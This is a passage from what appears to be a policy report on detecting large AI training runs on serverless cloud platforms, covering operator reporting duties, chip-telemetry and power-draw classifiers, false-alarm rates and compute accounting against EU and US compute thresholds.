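and the number of H100s needed at 40 per cent utilisation is

1.06 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2,700

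A customer using more than about 2,700 H100s on suspect jobs would therefore trigger an inspection long before its total reached 10^26. For the EU's 10^25 threshold, the equivalent is about 270 H100s, slightly more than four of Modal's largest clusters. Many companies that run popular AI services probably use that many chips without training anything, so the EU threshold could produce many more false alarms.

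The limit on data exchange is the size of the model multiplied by the expected number of updates, then reduced by a few factors of ten for safety. For a 200 GB model that needs 100,000 updates, sending the whole model each time would move 20 million GB, and reducing that a thousandfold gives a limit of 20 TB. If separate clusters averaged their copies of the model once an hour for 90 days, each would send about 430 TB, far above the limit.

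Seferis and Fist rely on analysis and report no test on cloud data. They show that certain kinds of splitting would leave traces if their assumptions hold, but they don't estimate how many honest customers the method would flag. They identify one case where the method fails, which is training in parallel with almost no exchange of data. The problem would be worse if the separate jobs could also be small. Low-communication training has so far worked in experiments much smaller than a frontier run, but Seferis and Fist recommend following the research closely and think that proof from the chips themselves might become necessary.

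### The five assumptions on serverless services

The method was designed around customers who rent large clusters directly, and serverless services weaken each of its assumptions to some degree.

| Assumption | Position on serverless services |
|---|---|
| Few capable providers | Still reasonable for frontier pre-training, but many more companies can generate rollouts or synthetic data |
| Providers can measure each job | The platform operator often can; the cloud provider may see only the machines that the operator rents |
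| Providers know their customers | The cloud provider knows the operator, and the operator knows the account holder |
| Providers can share information | The operators would have to take part as well |
| Developers are in a hurry | Still plausible, but a legal total can accumulate for years |

According to Seferis and Fist, a customer renting a cluster declares the number of machines and the duration in advance. A Modal customer chooses the chips for each job but doesn't have to commit to a total, and a Tinker customer declares no hardware. Measuring jobs as they run can replace the declaration, but the operator may be the only one who can match each measurement to a customer.

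Small jobs can also go uncounted. A week-long job on 64 H100s performs less than a sixtieth of the operations in the suggested limit for one job, and its rate of operations is also far below the rate limit. Unless the bandwidth test catches such a job, the provider will classify it as something other than training and leave it out of the customer's total. Rollout jobs are especially likely to be missed because machines generating text need to exchange little data with one another.

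A provider could instead add up all of a customer's accelerator-hours first, as Heim and colleagues propose for their upper bound, and examine individual jobs only if the total was large. This would lead it to examine more customers who do no training, but the method would not depend on recognising each small job correctly.

The data-exchange test would also have to change. Seferis and Fist expect an ordinary training run to exchange no data with the outside world, but a serverless job often reads its training data from one company's storage and saves checkpoints to another's. Fernhill's full checkpoints take up 1.4 TB each, so saving 15 would move 21 TB and exceed the example's 20 TB limit. The test can also miss data shared between jobs. When two jobs share files through a storage company, neither cloud provider sees any traffic between them, and only the storage company could show that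 both used the same files.

A detection method aimed at dangerous new models can ignore a developer that takes four years to train one, because that developer may no longer be at the frontier. The EU counts a model's cumulative training compute with no time limit, so small serverless jobs could still take a model over the threshold in its fifth year of training.

### A reporting duty for platform operators

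Most of these problems arise because the cloud provider's records don't identify the developer. The platform operator could supply much of the missing information by passing its usage records to the cloud provider. A basic record would need a customer identifier, the period covered and the accelerator-hours used on each type of chip. For a service billed per token, it would need the number of tokens processed and the model's active parameter count instead of accelerator-hours.

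Involving the intermediary has precedents. The January 2024 proposal would have made American providers require identity checks and training reports from their foreign resellers. The November 2026 rule already gives data centres a reason to ask who an intermediary is buying for, though only to find customers linked to the restricted countries.

The cloud provider's bill would also be a check on the operator's report. Suppose an operator rents 10 million H100-hours in a quarter and reports that customers used 8.5 million, its own work used 0.5 million, and 1 million were idle. The cloud provider can't verify this breakdown, but it can confirm the total. If the operator left out a customer that used 2 million hours, it would have to explain 3 million idle hours instead of 1 million, which an auditor might well question.

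The strongest argument against platform operators passing customer records to their cloud providers is that large providers sell AI services of their own, and a list of a rival platform's biggest customers would be valuable to them. Replacing names with identifiers helps, but a provider might still recognise a well-known developer from the size and timing of its jobs. Operators that use several clouds would also have to split their records among the providers, so no provider would see the whole.

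Reporting directly to a regulator avoids both problems. The operator would send its customer records to the regulator, the cloud provider would send only the operator's total, and the regulator would compare them. The regulator would have to avoid counting the same chips twice, because both reports describe them. The regulator, or a body acting for it, would then search for divided training, a task that Seferis and Fist assign to cloud providers.

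Requiring operators to report directly to the regulator works less well when they are abroad and outside its reach. A cloud provider can make reporting a condition of renting its machines, so requiring operators to report to their provider may be the only practical option for foreign operators. For domestic operators, direct reporting to the regulator seems better.

A reporting threshold would keep the cost of reporting down. If the threshold were 70,000 H100-hours a year, or about 10^23 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, a customer paying Modal's list price could spend roughly $280,000 in a year before being reported. A developer could still stay below the threshold by splitting its use across several platforms, so the regulator would need the power to request records of smaller customers when it had a reason to investigate.

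Under such a duty, a regulator could confirm how much accelerator time Fernhill bought from the platform by comparing the 1.69 million H100-hours in the operator's report with the rollouts row in Fernhill's ledger. The regulator would still need Fernhill's checkpoint and storage records to establish that the time went into this model and not another.

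## Detecting training from chip readings and power draw

Fernhill's ledger lists its 1.69 million serverless H100-hours as rollouts. If Fernhill had used some of them to train a model it left out of its records, the operator's report would be the same. Measurements taken while the chips run can help detect such training because they depend on the work the hardware did, not on the customer's description of it.

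### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether software could recognise training from telemetry, the readings that machines automatically produce about themselves. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, covering how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing in and out. Collecting these once a second doesn't noticeably slow the job or expose the customer's code, data or weights.

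The two researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with at most eight chips per run. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included scientific simulations and video processing. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as averages and repeating patterns. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, classified each window.

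Training is recognisable partly because it takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and partly because it repeats the same cycle. The classifier needs to use changes in the readings over time as well as the intensity of the arithmetic, because in a separate check, 101 of 286 non-training set-ups did as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does.

The classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate on runs it had not seen before. It flagged 98.9 per cent of the training windows (its recall) and 3.06 per cent of the others (its false-positive rate). It did worst on training disguised by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. When it had no examples of that kind of disguise, it detected between 43 and 87 per cent of this training.

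### How many alarms would be correct

Even with a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, most of the classifier's alarms could be wrong on a serverless platform, where nearly all the work may be something other than training. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 jobs are training, and the classifier judges each job from one window. It would flag 99 of the 100 training jobs and 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

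| Share of jobs that are training | Correct alarms per 10,000 jobs | False alarms per 10,000 jobs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

The test results hardly show the problem of false alarms, because 62 per cent of the recorded runs were training. If only 1 per cent of jobs were training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11 per cent, with no loss of recall, for nine out of ten alarms to be correct. An operator can make the classifier more cautious about flagging jobs, but it will then miss more training.

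Real jobs also last longer than one 30-second window. An hour-long job has 120 windows, and at a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, nearly four of them would raise a false alarm. An operator that investigated every alarm would therefore investigate most of its long jobs. Waiting until most of a job's windows were flagged would remove nearly all the false alarms if the errors were scattered at random, but a job that resembles training for 30 seconds may well resemble it all day. A regulator would need a false-positive rate for whole jobs, measured on ordinary customers' work.

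Alarms with this error rate are useful for choosing which records to examine, but they are much too unreliable to justify reporting a customer without looking further.

### Who takes the readings

A serverless customer controls its own program but not the machine it runs on, so the platform operator or cloud provider can usually take the readings without relying on the customer. These readings are enough to check a customer's report if the company taking them is honest.

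Checking the operator itself is harder because the readings pass through software it controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that chip makers designed the existing performance counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. Rahman and Tajdari say a regulator would need chips that protect the readings, sign them before sending, and check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

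A sensor outside the chip avoids this dependence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models new to their classifier. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in the chip's power when the weights were updated. The method requires physical access to the machine, and probably continuous monitoring on site.

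Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a sensor on one H200, but gave his detector no examples of training. He recorded the current while the chip did its declared work, and the detector flagged anything that looked different. It found all 188 episodes of training mixed in with text generation, some only five seconds long, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

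The recordings have to cover every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. On a platform such as Modal, whose customers can submit new code at any time, the operator would have to keep making new recordings or put up with constant alarms. The method looks more practical for a service that runs a short, fixed list of models.

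### Power at the level of a data centre

One meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method for such a meter and tested it on simulated data. During training, many chips calculate together, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange their updates, which takes less. The method relies on this cycle, which repeats about once a second. Serving a chatbot has no such steady cycle because requests arrive at irregular times.

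The method cuts a five-minute power record into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists or drifts slowly from one piece to the next. A test for one fixed frequency would lose track of a real training run, because overheating chips and congested networks change the run's pace.

In the simulations, one main job accounted for 90 per cent of the workload's peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. For each setting, the main job was training in 200 of the five-minute records and inference in another 200. With the false-alarm rate set at 1 per cent, the method detected nearly every main training run that had a steady rhythm and 96 per cent of those whose rhythm drifted most.

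The power meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. The meter must also be between the chips and any equipment that smooths the building's power draw.

There are 288 five-minute windows in a day, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per window means about three false alarms a day at a data centre with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows and aimed for a false alarm in only one in 1,000 honest runs. They got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. When the operator was trying to avoid detection, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs within a day. In a small-scale test, the most effective evasion needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same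 result, and that extra compute would count toward a threshold.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that nobody had published false-positive rates for detecting training from power. The October figures begin to provide them, but no one has yet tested the method on a real data centre. The researchers based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they devised the simulation of inference themselves and have not compared it with real power records. They also warn that generating text in large batches can produce a power rhythm like that of training. This matters for serverless platforms because batch generation is one of the jobs that suit them best.

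### Why energy use does not give the operation count

The rhythm doesn't show how large a run is, and total energy use is also a poor guide to its size. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that an A100 used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format.

They then calculated how much undeclared work an operator could do without its total energy use looking wrong. In the worst case, this was 1.16 times the most work the machine could have done in the declared number format. The ratio can exceed 1 because chips perform more operations per second in some other formats. When an inspector had the most access they considered, including the ability to re-run the declared work, the ratio fell to 0.059.

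A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at its full 16-bit rate can perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the same fraction applied to this cluster, the inspector could not rule out 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared work, which is enough to train a very large model and nearly twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting is a way to rule out a hidden run without having to recognise one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe it roughly as follows:

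1. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did.
2. An inspector checks the entries, for example by re-running some of the declared jobs.
3. The operator shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a run above the limit.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests another way to do the second step. A chip-hour counts as explained if outside sensors record the pattern of power or data traffic expected from a job that the inspector has already verified.

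A platform operator might rent 10 million H100-hours a quarter, or 40 million a year. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would need at least 1.4 million hours, even at the chips' full 8-bit rate. To rule one out, the operator must account for all but 3.5 per cent of its yearly hours, which is demanding but conceivable. To rule out a hidden run of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the lowest EU limit for modifying another company's model, it could leave only about 4,600 hours, or 0.01 per cent, unaccounted for.

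If the operator used Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to confirm that most of its hours were not training, the 3.06 per cent false-positive rate would leave up to 1.2 million hours in doubt, almost the whole allowance for the larger run. Unexplained hours add up from year to year because the EU total has no time limit. Two years with a million unexplained hours each would be enough for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP.

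Re-running jobs is also difficult. Scher and Thiergart designed their scheme for agreements between countries. Both sides would have to trust the data centre that repeats the work, which they call "a tall order". A domestic regulator could avoid some of that problem. But on a serverless platform the code and data belong to the customers, who may have deleted them or may refuse to hand them over. For those jobs, the inspector would have to rely on physical measurements.

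### Short jobs, shared chips and moved jobs

Short jobs are the easiest of these three complications to handle with chip readings. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98.15 per cent accurate with windows of only five seconds. A job lasting a few seconds might spend most of that time loading a model, but few jobs that short would add much towards a compute threshold. Billing records are the right source for adding up thousands of them.

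The data-centre meter is much less suitable. It needs five minutes of data, and Kimpson and colleagues tested it on a job that dominated the site's AI power draw. Modal's largest cluster has 64 GPUs, which would be 0.6 per cent of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre. The meter is therefore more likely to detect a frontier pre-training run than the smaller jobs that customers usually buy through serverless services.

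When several customers share a chip, its readings reflect their combined work. On Tinker, where customers share a base model, a classifier could correctly detect training all day, but its results wouldn't be enough to calculate any one customer's total training compute. Kimpson's test suggests that a sensor can detect training on a chip that is also generating text, but it can't show how much of the work belongs to each customer. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test chips that serve many users at once.

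When a job moves between machines, each machine has only part of its readings. If a 20-hour job stops after eight hours and resumes in another company's data centre, the first company sees an eight-hour training job and the second sees a 12-hour one. To learn that this was one job, an auditor needs records from the platform's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. An operator that uses compute accounting needs the same records for its register, or it may list the job twice or miss the second half.

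### Rollouts and synthetic data

Even a perfect classifier will label the generation of rollouts and synthetic data as inference. The EU total includes private synthetic data and probably rollouts, but generating them may produce the same chip readings and power draw as a chatbot answering customers. The difference is that a training job uses the text afterwards, perhaps weeks later and in another building.

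A perfect classifier applied to every chip that Fernhill used would have flagged only the pre-training and the updates. Like the audit of cloud providers, it would have missed the work that took the model over the EU threshold.

Conversely, a classifier can correctly flag training that a provider may leave out of the EU total, such as the training of a reward model. An auditor who added up all the flagged hours could therefore get a total that was too high or too low, even if the classifier made no errors.

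Storage logs are the best way to find which text generation counts toward training compute, because they can link generated text to the training job that read it. Chip readings can then help check that the job that wrote the text ran for as long as recorded in the ledger.

### Tracing a detected job to a model

Suppose a cloud provider's classifier flags eight H100s as training from 14:00 to 22:00 on 3 June. The provider knows which machine they are in and that a platform operator rents it. To connect those hours to a model, an auditor would need four more records:

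- **Scheduler record:** gives the job that ran on the machine, any other machines it used, and whether it had started somewhere else.
- **Customer record:** gives the account that submitted the job and the company that owns the account.
- **Storage log:** gives the checkpoint that the job read and the one it wrote.
- **Job ledger:** gives the model that the checkpoints belong to and how the developer treated the job.

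The platform operator holds the first two, and the developer or its storage company holds the others. If the ledger has no row for the job, either the job was omitted or it was an experiment that contributed to no model, and the auditor has to ask the developer which.

The auditor must still calculate the number of operations, and cannot use the chip's "GPU utilisation" reading as the utilisation figure in the hardware formula. The flagged period amounts to 64 H100-hours, or 9.1 × 10^19 FLOP at an assumed 40 per cent utilisation.

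An auditor can trace an alarm from the chip readings to a customer only if the operator keeps its scheduler records for at least as long as the readings. Each record should contain the chip identifiers, start and end times, job number and customer account. If the operator deletes these records after 30 days, an auditor who follows up an alarm later than that will be able to identify the machine but not the customer.
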